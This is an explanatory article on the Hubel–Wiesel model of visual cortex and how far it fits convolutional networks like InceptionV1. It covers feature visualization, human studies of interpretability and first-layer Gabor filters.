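# The Hubel–Wiesel hierarchy as a guide to convolutional vision networks: where it held and where it failed

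## What Hubel and Wiesel found, and the five expectations drawn from it

The Hubel–Wiesel hierarchy is an account of how the mammalian brain analyses an image in stages. The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed it around 1960, after recording the electrical activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found cells that respond to an edge or a bar at a particular angle, and proposed that cells with more complex responses get their input from cells with simpler ones. The work earned them a share of the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine and became the textbook picture of early vision.

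A convolutional neural network is a computer program that classifies images by passing them through a series of layers, each a bank of small learned filters. Its design derives partly from the hierarchy. When researchers began to look inside such networks, many expected the same progression, from edges to curves and corners to parts of objects. They were partly right. "The hierarchy" is several separate claims, which different people made at different times and on very unequal evidence, so it helps to separate them before testing any.

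### The recordings

Light that reaches the retina drives ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the lateral geniculate body, a relay in the thalamus. Geniculate cells send fibres to the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain, now usually called V1 and also known as the striate cortex or area 17. A cell's receptive field is the region of the retina, or of the visual scene, where light can change the cell's firing. Stephen Kuffler showed in 1953 that the receptive fields of ganglion cells in the cat are round, with a centre and a surrounding ring that have opposite effects on firing. In an "on-centre" cell, light on the centre raises the firing rate and light on the ring lowers it; an "off-centre" cell has the opposite arrangement.

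Hubel and Wiesel applied Kuffler's method to the cortex. They anaesthetised a cat, paralysed its eye muscles to keep the image still, and advanced a fine tungsten electrode until it picked up the impulses of one cell. Then they shone small spots of light at one place after another and noted where the light excited or suppressed the cell. For about a month they learned little this way. Hubel (1981) recounts in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that they were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the apparatus when the cell suddenly began to fire hard. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of orientations.

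Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, based their first full account on 45 cells from 24 cats, each cell studied for two to nine hours. The receptive fields had excitatory and inhibitory regions, as in the retina, but the regions lay side by side instead of one inside the other. One cell had an upright excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on either side. A slit of light 1° wide and 8° long drove the cell strongly when upright and had no effect when horizontal. This was because the upright slit fell along the excitatory strip, while the horizontal one covered only a little of the strip and much of both flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancelled. A large spot over the whole field failed to drive the cell for the same reason.

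Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, reported on a larger sample of 303 cells from 40 cats and classed 233 as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell has distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposed regions, and one can roughly predict the cell's response to any shape from a map of these regions. The cell responds to an edge or bar of one orientation at one exact position, and tilting the stimulus by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The count of simple cells is somewhat uncertain because the experimenters studied 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli, and they allowed that some of those might have shown complex properties on closer study.

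Small spots either had no effect on complex cells or produced a muddle of responses from all over the field, so the experimenters had to find an effective stimulus by trial and error. It was again a slit, an edge or a dark bar at a fixed orientation, but now its exact position hardly mattered. One cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16° across. Today, complex cells are also expected to tolerate a swap of the edge's light and dark sides. The 1962 definition did not include this property, and the cell just mentioned lacked it. With the light on the left it fired when the stimulus came on, and with the light on the right it fired when the stimulus went off.

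In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel reported a third type of cell in two neighbouring areas of the cat's cortex, areas 18 and 19. These cells responded to a line of limited length, and responded less as the line grew longer. Hubel and Wiesel named them hypercomplex because they thought they were the next step in an ordered series. Such cells were later found in V1 too, and Bogdan Dreher found some that resembled simple cells in every respect except sensitivity to length. By 1981 Hubel preferred the term "end-stopped", which describes the property without assigning the cells a place in the series. In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel reported the same types of cell in monkeys, with smaller receptive fields on average and finer tuning for orientation than in the cat.

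### The wiring proposal of 1962

Hubel and Wiesel went beyond their recordings in the discussion at the end of the 1962 paper, where they proposed a two-step hierarchy of connections between cells.

If several on-centre geniculate cells have round centres along a straight line on the retina, and all of them excite one cortical cell, a slit of light along that line covers every centre at once and gives the cortical cell strong input. A slit at right angles to the line covers perhaps one centre and falls on the inhibitory surrounds of the neighbouring geniculate cells. The cortical cell therefore has a long excitatory strip with inhibitory flanks, which is the field of a simple cell. Off-centre geniculate cells in the right places could strengthen the flanks.

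A cell will behave like a complex cell if it is excited by several simple cells that share one orientation but have fields at slightly different positions across a patch of the retina. An edge of that orientation will activate at least one of the simple cells wherever it falls in the patch, and that is enough to drive the higher cell.

A simple cell responds only when many of its inputs are active together, so it is more selective than they are, whereas a complex cell responds when only one or a few of its inputs are active, so it is less selective than they are. Hubel and Wiesel noted that the complex cell's lower selectivity broke the trend towards greater specificity. Nearly every later model alternates these two operations.

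Hubel and Wiesel had not tested this scheme directly. That would have required recording from a cortical cell and then from each of the cells feeding it, and they judged the available techniques hopelessly inadequate. Their evidence was circumstantial but not weak. They had found no cells with fields intermediate between the geniculate and simple types. They had also found that cells with the same orientation sit together in columns running through the depth of the cortex, with their field positions staggered by about the amount the scheme requires, so the cells that should be connected are at least neighbours. They still called the diagrams "obviously tentative" and warned against taking them literally. Nineteen years later Hubel described them as a few examples among several plausible possibilities, said that the actual circuit for orientation was still unknown, and added that simple cells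 are awkwardly scarce in the monkey.

### From the cortex to engineering

Engineers adopted the proposal with fewer reservations. The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima read the 1962 and 1965 papers as describing a single chain, from geniculate cells through simple and complex cells to lower-order and then higher-order hypercomplex cells. In his reading, the arrangement between simple and complex cells was repeated higher up the chain. In 1980 he used this design to build a working pattern recogniser, the neocognitron. It alternates layers of "S-cells", which respond to a particular local arrangement of the previous layer's outputs, with layers of "C-cells", which respond when any of a group of similar S-cells at nearby positions responds. Cells in higher layers have larger receptive fields, require more complicated patterns and tolerate larger shifts in a pattern's position. The network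 learned without labelled examples.

From 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained networks of related design on labelled handwritten digits, using backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts every weight in the network to reduce the error of the final answer. The designer fixes the sizes of the filters and the order of the layers, but training determines what the filters detect. Researchers therefore have to examine a trained network to find out whether its filters detect edges, or anything else a physiologist would recognise.

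In 1999, Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio returned to the biology with a model that became known as HMAX. In the primate brain, visual signals pass from V1 through areas including V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where some cells respond to whole objects. HMAX models this whole path with alternating stages of combination and pooling. Its distinctive claim is that a pooling cell takes the maximum of its inputs, whereas a plain reading of the 1962 scheme would suggest their sum. HMAX uses the maximum because several poor matches can add up to the same response as one good match, so a sum would not reliably indicate whether the cell's pattern was present.

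### Inside a convolutional layer

For example, suppose every row of an image reads 0 0 0 1 1 1, where 0 is dark and 1 is light, so there is a vertical edge down the middle. A filter two pixels wide and two high has a weight of −1 on each left-hand pixel and +1 on each right-hand pixel. Its response at each position is the sum of the four pixel values multiplied by their weights. The response is 0 over the dark area and −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 over the light area. Where the filter straddles the edge, the response is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Sliding the filter along the row, which is called convolution, therefore gives 0 0 2 0 0. A horizontal edge gives 0 everywhere.

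If the light and dark sides change places, the response at the edge becomes −2. A convolutional layer normally passes its sums through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the reversed edge gives an output of zero. The filter now behaves much like a simple cell, responding to an edge of one orientation and one polarity at one position.

The next step, max pooling, keeps only the largest output within a small window. With the original edge, the first three outputs are 0 0 2, and their maximum is 2. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, they become 0 2 0, and the maximum is still 2. The pooled response stays the same when the edge moves, as a complex cell's does.

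The grid of outputs from one filter is a channel. Because the same weights apply at every position, researchers treat the whole channel as one artificial neuron, or unit. A layer contains many units. From the second layer on, each filter spans all the channels of the layer below, so a 3×3 filter above a layer of 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Researchers can inspect these weights, but Hubel and Wiesel never had anything comparable for a cortical cell.

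InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is the network that researchers have examined most closely in this way. Christian Szegedy and colleagues built it in 2014. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet contest, many of them dog breeds. Its first five layers hold 1,056 units. The last column of the table gives the width of the network's equivalent of a receptive field, which is the largest patch of the image that can affect one unit at one position.

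| Layer | Filters | Units | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | several sizes in parallel | 256 | up to 59 |
| mixed3b | several sizes in parallel | 480 | up to 91 |

Max pooling follows conv2d0 and conv2d2. The first of these pooling steps gives conv2d1 a wider receptive field than conv2d0, even though conv2d1's own filters cover a single position. Each "mixed" layer runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling branch in parallel, then stacks the results. Seven more mixed layers follow mixed3b, then an averaging step and the final classifier.

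### The five expectations

The hierarchical picture leads to five expectations about a network like this one. They are logically independent, so any of them could fail while the others held.

1. Edges first: the first stage detects oriented edges.
2. Tolerance by pooling: a unit tolerates shifts in position because it gathers the outputs of several units that detect the same pattern at different places, any one of which is enough to drive it.
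3. Complexity by combination: each stage detects arrangements of the things that the stage before it detects.
4. One unit per feature: a single unit carries a single feature, that is, one property of the image, and a strong response means that the property is present.
5. Shape as the goal: what the stages build up, and what the network's final decision rests on, is the shape of objects.

Hubel and Wiesel measured the basis of the first expectation, and nobody seriously disputes the measurement. But it applies less directly to networks than it seems to. Oriented cells form the first stage of the cat's cortex, which follows two stages with round fields, the retina and the geniculate, whereas conv2d0 works directly on pixels. Hubel and Wiesel also worked almost entirely with white light, so their cat recordings give little idea of what a first layer should do with colour.

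The second expectation is their conjecture about complex cells, in the form I have just given for the 1962 wiring.

It needs one refinement for networks, because they can pool in two ways. The fixed max-pooling step merges neighbouring positions within one channel, while learned weights can combine several channels in one later unit.

The third expectation comes from a one-sentence conjecture in the 1959 paper, where Hubel and Wiesel suggested that cells driven by slits and boundaries may converge on higher-order cells that need still more complex stimuli. In their own recordings, they traced this progression only as far as the end-stopped cells. Fukushima and later modellers extended it to parts and objects.

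The fourth expectation comes chiefly from the physiologist Horace Barlow, who built on work on the frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that five classes of ganglion cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different specific pattern. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that at first neither he nor his fellow physiologist Keffer Hartline believed much of it. In 1972 his *Single Units and Sensation* turned the idea into a general doctrine. It proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word denotes, and that the faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its pattern is present. Under this doctrine several neurons can be active for one percept, but no neuron stands for several unrelated things.

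Hubel and Wiesel were more guarded. In 1962 they considered what would follow if cells responsive to specific forms existed, but only as an assumption. In his Nobel lecture, Hubel objected to calling orientation-selective cells line detectors, since they are "no more line detectors than they are curve detectors". Each cell responds to the direction of a short segment, and if perceiving a line or a curve depends on such cells, it presumably depends on a set of them.

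The fifth expectation can also be traced to the 1962 paper. Hubel and Wiesel speculated that complex cells might help an animal recognise a form wherever it appears, because the cells respond to the orientation of borders more than to their location. Other possible uses they suggested included perceiving movement and compensating for small eye movements. Shape recognition became the purpose of the whole hierarchy only with the neocognitron and HMAX. A network trained on ImageNet has no such purpose built in. Training rewards correct labels, so the network can use any property of the photograph that helps predict them.

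## Methods borrowed from visual neuroscience, and how far they can be trusted

Several of the methods for finding out what a trained unit detects come straight from physiology. Others depend on access to the network's weights.

### Synthesising a preferred stimulus

Hubel and Wiesel searched for the stimulus that drove a cell hardest. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace a line from that search to feature visualization, in which a computer synthesises an image to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009 as "activation maximization". If *a*(*x*) is the unit's response to an image *x*, the goal is

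*x*\* = arg max *a*(*x*),

the image at which the response is greatest. The computer starts from random noise, calculates how the response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps, and repeats. Backpropagation supplies the derivatives, as it does in training, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

A two-by-two filter with weights of −1 on the left and +1 on the right has a response of 0, before the ReLU, to a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5. Brightening a right-hand pixel raises the response and brightening a left-hand pixel lowers it, so a step of 0.1 takes the left side to 0.4, the right side to 0.6 and the response to 0.4. After five steps, the image is a vertical edge, black on the left and white on the right, and the response is 2. In a first layer, this shows nothing that the filter's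 weights don't already show, so the method is useful mainly for deeper units, whose weights apply to the outputs of other units rather than to pixels.

For deeper units, however, the bare procedure usually produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit and looks like nothing. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image, which a network classifies as a bell pepper. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty *R*(*x*), called a regulariser, for images that look unnatural:

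*x*\* = arg max [*a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)].

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sorts the regularisers into three families. Frequency penalties penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They suppress noise, but also genuine edges. Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can grow. Learned priors confine the search to images that resemble real photographs, often by using a second network to generate them. These give the most lifelike results, but it may be unclear whether a dog's ear came from the unit or from the prior. For most of their own images, Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. They also represented the image as a sum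 of waves instead of a grid of pixels, which further reduced the noise.

Even a clean image can mislead, because a unit may respond to several kinds of thing and the optimisation tends to find one. For unit 143 in the layer mixed4a, the plain method produced two eyes and some downward curves, which looks like the top of a dog's head. The remedy in *Feature Visualization* is a diversity term. The computer synthesises several images together and builds a table *G* for each, in which the entry *G*ᵢⱼ is the response of channel *i* multiplied by that of channel *j*, summed over all positions. The table records which patterns occur together, regardless of where. The diversity term is

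*C* = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(*G*ₐ, *G*_b),

where the cosine measures how alike two tables are, so maximising *C* along with the response pushes the images apart. For unit 143, some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. What they had in common was fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and they included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of a dog's coat. The term has a fault of its own, since the pressure to differ can add unrelated details to an image, such as eyes.

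### Photographs, drawings and weights

A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that excite the unit most. These "dataset examples" show how the unit responds to real photographs, but not why. If the top photographs show a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Researchers commonly look at the top nine, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that these may represent only one of several things that excite the unit. Sampling photographs across the whole range of responses is safer.

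Drawn stimuli allow finer control. The researcher varies one property, such as orientation, and plots the response as a tuning curve, which shows the preferred value and how quickly the response falls away on either side. In *Zoom In*, the essay that launched the circuits research on InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thank the vision scientist Brian Wandell for pushing them in 2019 "on not using tuning curves and the importance of families of neurons". The first part of the phrase is ambiguous, but it presumably means that they had neglected tuning curves, since the essay goes on to rely on them. The two pieces of advice belong together because a family of units in one layer whose peaks are spread over the full circle is much harder to dismiss as an accident than one unit with a peak at one angle.

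The last method is to read the weights. With a 5×5 filter, an earlier unit connects to a later one through a grid of 25 weights. A positive weight means the earlier unit excites the later one when it responds at that position, and a negative weight means it inhibits it. If we know what the earlier units detect, we can work out from these grids what the later unit should detect. In many branches of InceptionV1, a 1×1 filter comes before the 3×3 or 5×5 one. Olah and colleagues simplify by multiplying the two together, which ignores a ReLU between them.

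### Seven arguments for a curve detector

Olah and colleagues combine these methods into seven arguments that certain units in mixed3b detect curves. They offer the list as a general toolkit because none of the arguments is specific to curves.

| Argument | What the researchers report | What they need access to |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Synthesised images reliably contain curves | Responses and weights |
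| Dataset examples | The photographs that excite the unit most contain curves at the expected angle | Responses |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite the unit; straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly | Responses |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit stops responding and the next in the family starts | Responses |
| Feature implementation | The incoming weights spell out a procedure for detecting curves | Weights |
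| Feature use | Later units that take input from the unit detect circles, spirals and other curved things | Weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights that a researcher sets by hand produce similar units | Weights |

The essay credits dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves to visual neuroscience. The last three arguments in the table are possible only because every weight is visible. Feature visualization falls in between, because it shares the physiologist's aim but computes its derivatives from the weights. As a substitute, some neuroscientists have trained a network to predict a cell's responses and then optimised images on that network. Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, doubts that this establishes a cause to the same degree, because an image may contain details that excite the network but have no effect on the cell.

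Olah and colleagues say that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the image is there to make the unit respond more. This claim is too strong when a regulariser has also shaped the image, a caveat Olah added a year later. They are more careful about the toolkit as a whole, conceding that a unit might have a rare second cause of firing and that many of the smaller incoming weights have no known role.

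Olah, who disclaims much knowledge of neuroscience, also explains why studying a network is so much easier than studying a brain. Hubel and Wiesel recorded their cells one at a time. In a network, a researcher can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and return later to the same units unchanged. There are also far fewer units to study. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons, but the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units because they share weights, so researchers can study every one. They can also delete a unit, force it to a chosen value or alter a single connection. Two laboratories can examine the identical network, whereas no two brains have the same cells.

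Access on this scale does not guarantee understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They think such a network is far easier to understand through the code than through its tuning or connections, and suspect that the same is true of brains. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, finds little empirical evidence that the standard tools of systems neuroscience are good at quickly identifying what they are meant to find, and proposes testing them on artificial networks.

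### How expectation steers the reading

Tuning curves measure a unit's response only to the stimuli a researcher chooses, so they can miss other things the unit responds to. Hubel and Wiesel spent a month unsuccessfully testing cortical cells with spots of light, which had worked for cells in the retina, before they discovered by accident that a line produced a response. Similarly, a researcher who expects a unit to detect curves may test it with curves of every radius and angle and measure those responses precisely, without learning whether it also responds to fur. Adding straight lines and corners makes the test fairer, but it still covers only shapes.

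The choice of units also matters. Olah and colleagues describe curve detectors as the kind of feature one might have guessed in advance, and contrast them with high-low frequency detectors, which confused them at first. A convincing case for curve detectors shows that such units exist, but it is weak evidence of how many units fit the hierarchy, because the researchers did not choose their examples at random. Names can also mislead. Anyone who expected parts of objects and saw only the first synthesised image for unit 143 would have labelled it "dog head" without checking further.

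Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe how a liking for edges misled much of the field about saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reset networks' trained weights to random values and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. Many of the maps also looked much like the output of a plain edge detector, which doesn't depend on any network. Because people find edges meaningful, the maps seemed right whatever the network was doing. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting visualizations to a Rorschach test, in which researchers can find their own biases confirmed.

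### Can people predict a unit's response?

Researchers can go beyond private impressions by testing whether people can use the images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the main condition, participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a unit and nine from the opposite extreme of its responses. These were either photographs or synthetic images made by the method of *Feature Visualization*. Participants also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that excited the unit.

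The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% and 91% under the same presentation, with no significant difference between experts and lay people. It also didn't matter much whether the units were chosen at random or selected by Olah and colleagues as especially interpretable. At least for this task, that partly allays the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is.

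The comparison favours photographs in one respect. Reference and test images came from the same collection, so anything that regularly appears with the true cause of a unit's response helps the participant as much as the cause itself. If a unit detects birds and the birds sit on branches, a participant who looks for branches will score well. Feature visualization is mainly supposed to separate causes from the things that accompany them, but the task does not measure this. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images, and participants clearly did better at that with photographs.

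The test was also as easy as they could make it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) first repeated it across nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 people online. The networks had between 6.8 million weights (InceptionV1) and 89 million, and their training sets had between about 1 million and 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all of them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. For most networks, a layer's depth did not predict the score either, which is mildly surprising if early layers represent simple edges and later ones complicated parts.

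Then they made the task harder for two of the networks. They took the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very extremes, and left the reference images unchanged. Scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and close to chance when they were synthetic. The responses formed one smooth distribution with no separate cluster at the top, so there was no sign that the unit's function had changed. A name based on the images that produce a unit's strongest responses may therefore describe a small fraction of what the unit does. This is a good reason to prefer tuning curves and samples from the whole range, though the experiment included neither.

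### Do synthetic images travel the same route as photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked the synthetic images without human judges. They used the last layer of an ordinary InceptionV1, where each unit is known to stand for one ImageNet class. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should excite much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity by rank correlation, scaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. Synthetic images scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the scores rose only in the last third.

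Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, but the layers that failed include ones that supposedly detect parts of objects. However, the test covers only images made for the last layer, so its result does not automatically apply to an image made for a curve unit in mixed3b, which passes through only a handful of layers. The same researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, so the method cannot protect against a dishonest developer.

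Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that knowing a unit's extreme responses reveals little about its responses to other images. Suppose a visualization gives the two images at which a unit's response is greatest and least, together with both values. Always guessing the midpoint between those values gives an error of at most half the range. They prove that no method of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with exactly the same two extremes on which the method is wrong by at least half the range for some input. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only ever increase.

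The theorem concerns guarantees over every possible image, including noise, so real units may be more predictable on real photographs. The 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured suggests that they are, near the extremes of activation, but the collapse in accuracy on the harder test suggests that the problem also occurs in practice. Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualization for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other methods, such as dataset examples.

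The basic technique has changed little since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses Erhan's objective and gradient ascent. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object that current methods often produce unrecognisable images full of repeated patterns. They propose matching distributions instead, which brings the result closer to the statistics of real images. Their images are easier to understand, including on modern networks. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert pointed out in 2017 that the closer a method keeps to real photographs, the more it risks bringing back the misleading correlations that synthesis was meant to remove.

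### Selectivity, and the reply from circuits

Even if a unit responds to curves and little else, the network may hardly use it. Leavitt and Morcos raise this objection to the study of "selectivity" in general, which characterises a neuron by what it responds to. They trace the practice to neuroscience, and to Hubel and Wiesel among others. They argue that it encourages people to assume that each unit has a well-defined role and that a single unit is representative of the network.

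Class selectivity is how much a unit's response varies from one category of image to another. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues deleted units one at a time and concluded that highly selective units were no more important than less selective ones, and perhaps less. Another group, which deleted many units cumulatively, found selectivity mildly useful. Deletion is a flawed test, though, because the network learned its other weights with the deleted units present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and these performed about as well, and sometimes better. This weakens the case for units that stand for whole objects. It does not bear directly on edge or curve units, since a unit can be sharply tuned to curves and respond equally to clocks, cups and wheels.

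They ask for better hypotheses and show how to build one with an example. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to disprove. The prediction "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some proves little. Predicting that deleting such neurons will lower accuracy is better, because it tests whether they causally affect performance. Their strongest version predicts that deleting curve-selective units will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. It also includes a rival prediction that, if the network relies on curve information spread across many units, removing the combined direction across those units should do more damage than removing single units.

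The circuits researchers can answer part of this. Olah and colleagues argue that a claim about a circuit is falsifiable, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. The handwritten circuit is the most demanding example. A researcher who had merely read curves into suggestive pictures would have no reason to expect weights set by hand from that reading to reproduce the units' behaviour. By 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues had gone further, replacing a large piece of a network with a hand-built version.

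A working replica shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient for the behaviour the researchers tested. It does not show that the many small weights they left out do nothing, or that the network depends on curves to classify photographs. Olah and colleagues accept that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole model, and hope that enough of them together will explain the whole. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly finds that causal and mechanistic work meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than most, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable, but that a proper test needs predictable effects, clear criteria for failure and a stable unit to intervene on. Stable units are hard to find because of polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

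## The first layers: oriented edges and tolerance to position

The weights of conv2d0 apply directly to pixels, so displaying them as small coloured pictures shows what each unit detects. This makes "edges first" the easiest of the five expectations to check. Checking "tolerance by pooling" requires only one more layer, because conv2d1 combines the outputs of conv2d0 with a single weight for each pair of units.

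### Gabor filters

Vision scientists usually model a simple cell's receptive field as a Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. The formula, as in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026), is

*G*(*x*, *y*) = *A* exp(−(*x*² + *y*²) / 2*σ*²) cos((2π/*λ*)(*x* cos *θ* + *y* sin *θ*) − *α*),

where *x* and *y* give the position relative to the filter's centre. The cosine draws the stripes, and the exponential is a round, bell-shaped window that makes them fade.

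- *A* is the overall strength.
- *σ* is the width of the window.
- *λ* is the wavelength, the distance from one bright stripe to the next.
- *θ* is the direction that runs across the stripes, so *θ* = 0 gives upright stripes.
- *α* is the phase, which slides the stripes sideways under the window.

With *α* = 0, the filter has a bright stripe in the middle and a dark one on either side, like the cat cell with an upright excitatory strip and inhibitory flanks. With *α* = 90°, it is dark on the left and bright on the right, so it detects edges. The two-by-two filter with weights of −1 and +1 is a crude version of this edge detector. Adding 180° to the phase *α* turns any Gabor filter into its negative.

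The ratio of *σ* to *λ* determines how many stripes are visible. Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, set *σ* to 40% of *λ*, which they consider representative of orientation-tuned cells in monkeys and cats. At that setting, the dark stripes beside a central bright one are a little under half as strong, and the next bright stripes are almost invisible.

In every vision model that the circuits researchers had examined by 2020, the first layer consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters. The colour-contrast filters respond where roughly complementary colours meet, such as blue and yellow. The first expectation therefore holds for these models, but it does not cover the colour-contrast filters.

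InceptionV1 fits the pattern less neatly than other models. Most units in conv2d0 belong to one of the two types, but their filters look messy. The researchers suspect, though they cannot be sure, that this is because the training signal did not reach the early layers very well. Backpropagation carries that signal backwards from the error at the output, and InceptionV1 came before batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs during training, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Both techniques make deep networks much easier to train. If the researchers are right, the messy filters result from how engineers trained networks in 2014 and are not evidence against the idea that the first layer detects edges.

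### Why the filters come in opposite pairs

Gabor filters in a network's first layer almost always come in pairs that are negatives of each other. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, measured this in AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. For each filter, they found the lowest cosine similarity with any other filter in the same layer, where −1 means an exact negative. These values were clearly negative in AlexNet's first layer and moved towards zero in deeper layers. For random filters, they were only slightly below zero.

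They attributed the pairs to the ReLU. The ReLU removes a filter's response to a reversed edge, so that information is lost unless a second filter detects the opposite polarity. To test this, they replaced the ReLU in the early layers with a version that passes on both the positive part of a response and the positive part of its negative. The pairs disappeared, as predicted. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, a network with this change and half as many weights had an average error of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original.

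Simple cells are similarly constrained because they cannot fire at a negative rate. Pairs of opposite polarity are therefore a sensible solution for both systems, and both could have them without any deeper resemblance.

### From simple to complex Gabor units

Some units in conv2d1 detect an edge of one orientation but are fairly insensitive to its exact position and to which side is dark. The circuits researchers call them complex Gabor units, after complex cells. They have this tolerance because each has positive weights from several conv2d0 filters of similar orientation, including filters that are negatives of each other. This is an early example of a union over cases, in which separate units detect variants of a pattern and a later unit responds to any of them.

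To see why several filters are necessary, consider a striped pattern with the same orientation and wavelength as a filter. Let *φ* be the pattern's phase relative to the filter, so that moving the pattern by a quarter of a wavelength changes *φ* by 90°. If the best possible response is 1, the filter's output after the ReLU is

max(0, cos *φ*).

Mallat, Zhang and Rochette (2018), in *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive this result for first-layer filters in general. The unit gives no output for half of all phases.

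The negative filter gives max(0, −cos *φ*), and adding the two gives |cos *φ*|. The sum responds to both polarities but still falls to zero at 90° and 270°, where neither filter responds. A second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, gives |sin *φ*|, which is largest exactly where the first pair fails. The four filters together give

|cos *φ*| + |sin *φ*|,

which never falls below 1 or rises above √2, or about 1.41.

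| Phase *φ* | One filter | Filter and its negative | All four filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining ripple shrinks as the pool includes more phases. With four evenly spaced filters, the weakest response is 71% of the strongest, and with eight it is 92%.

This is an idealised case, because InceptionV1's filters are not perfect Gabors at exact quarter-cycle steps, and training may not give them equal weights. The max pooling between conv2d0 and conv2d1 also fills some of the gaps before conv2d1 combines the filters' outputs. The tolerance extends over only a few pixels because receptive fields in conv2d1 are still small.

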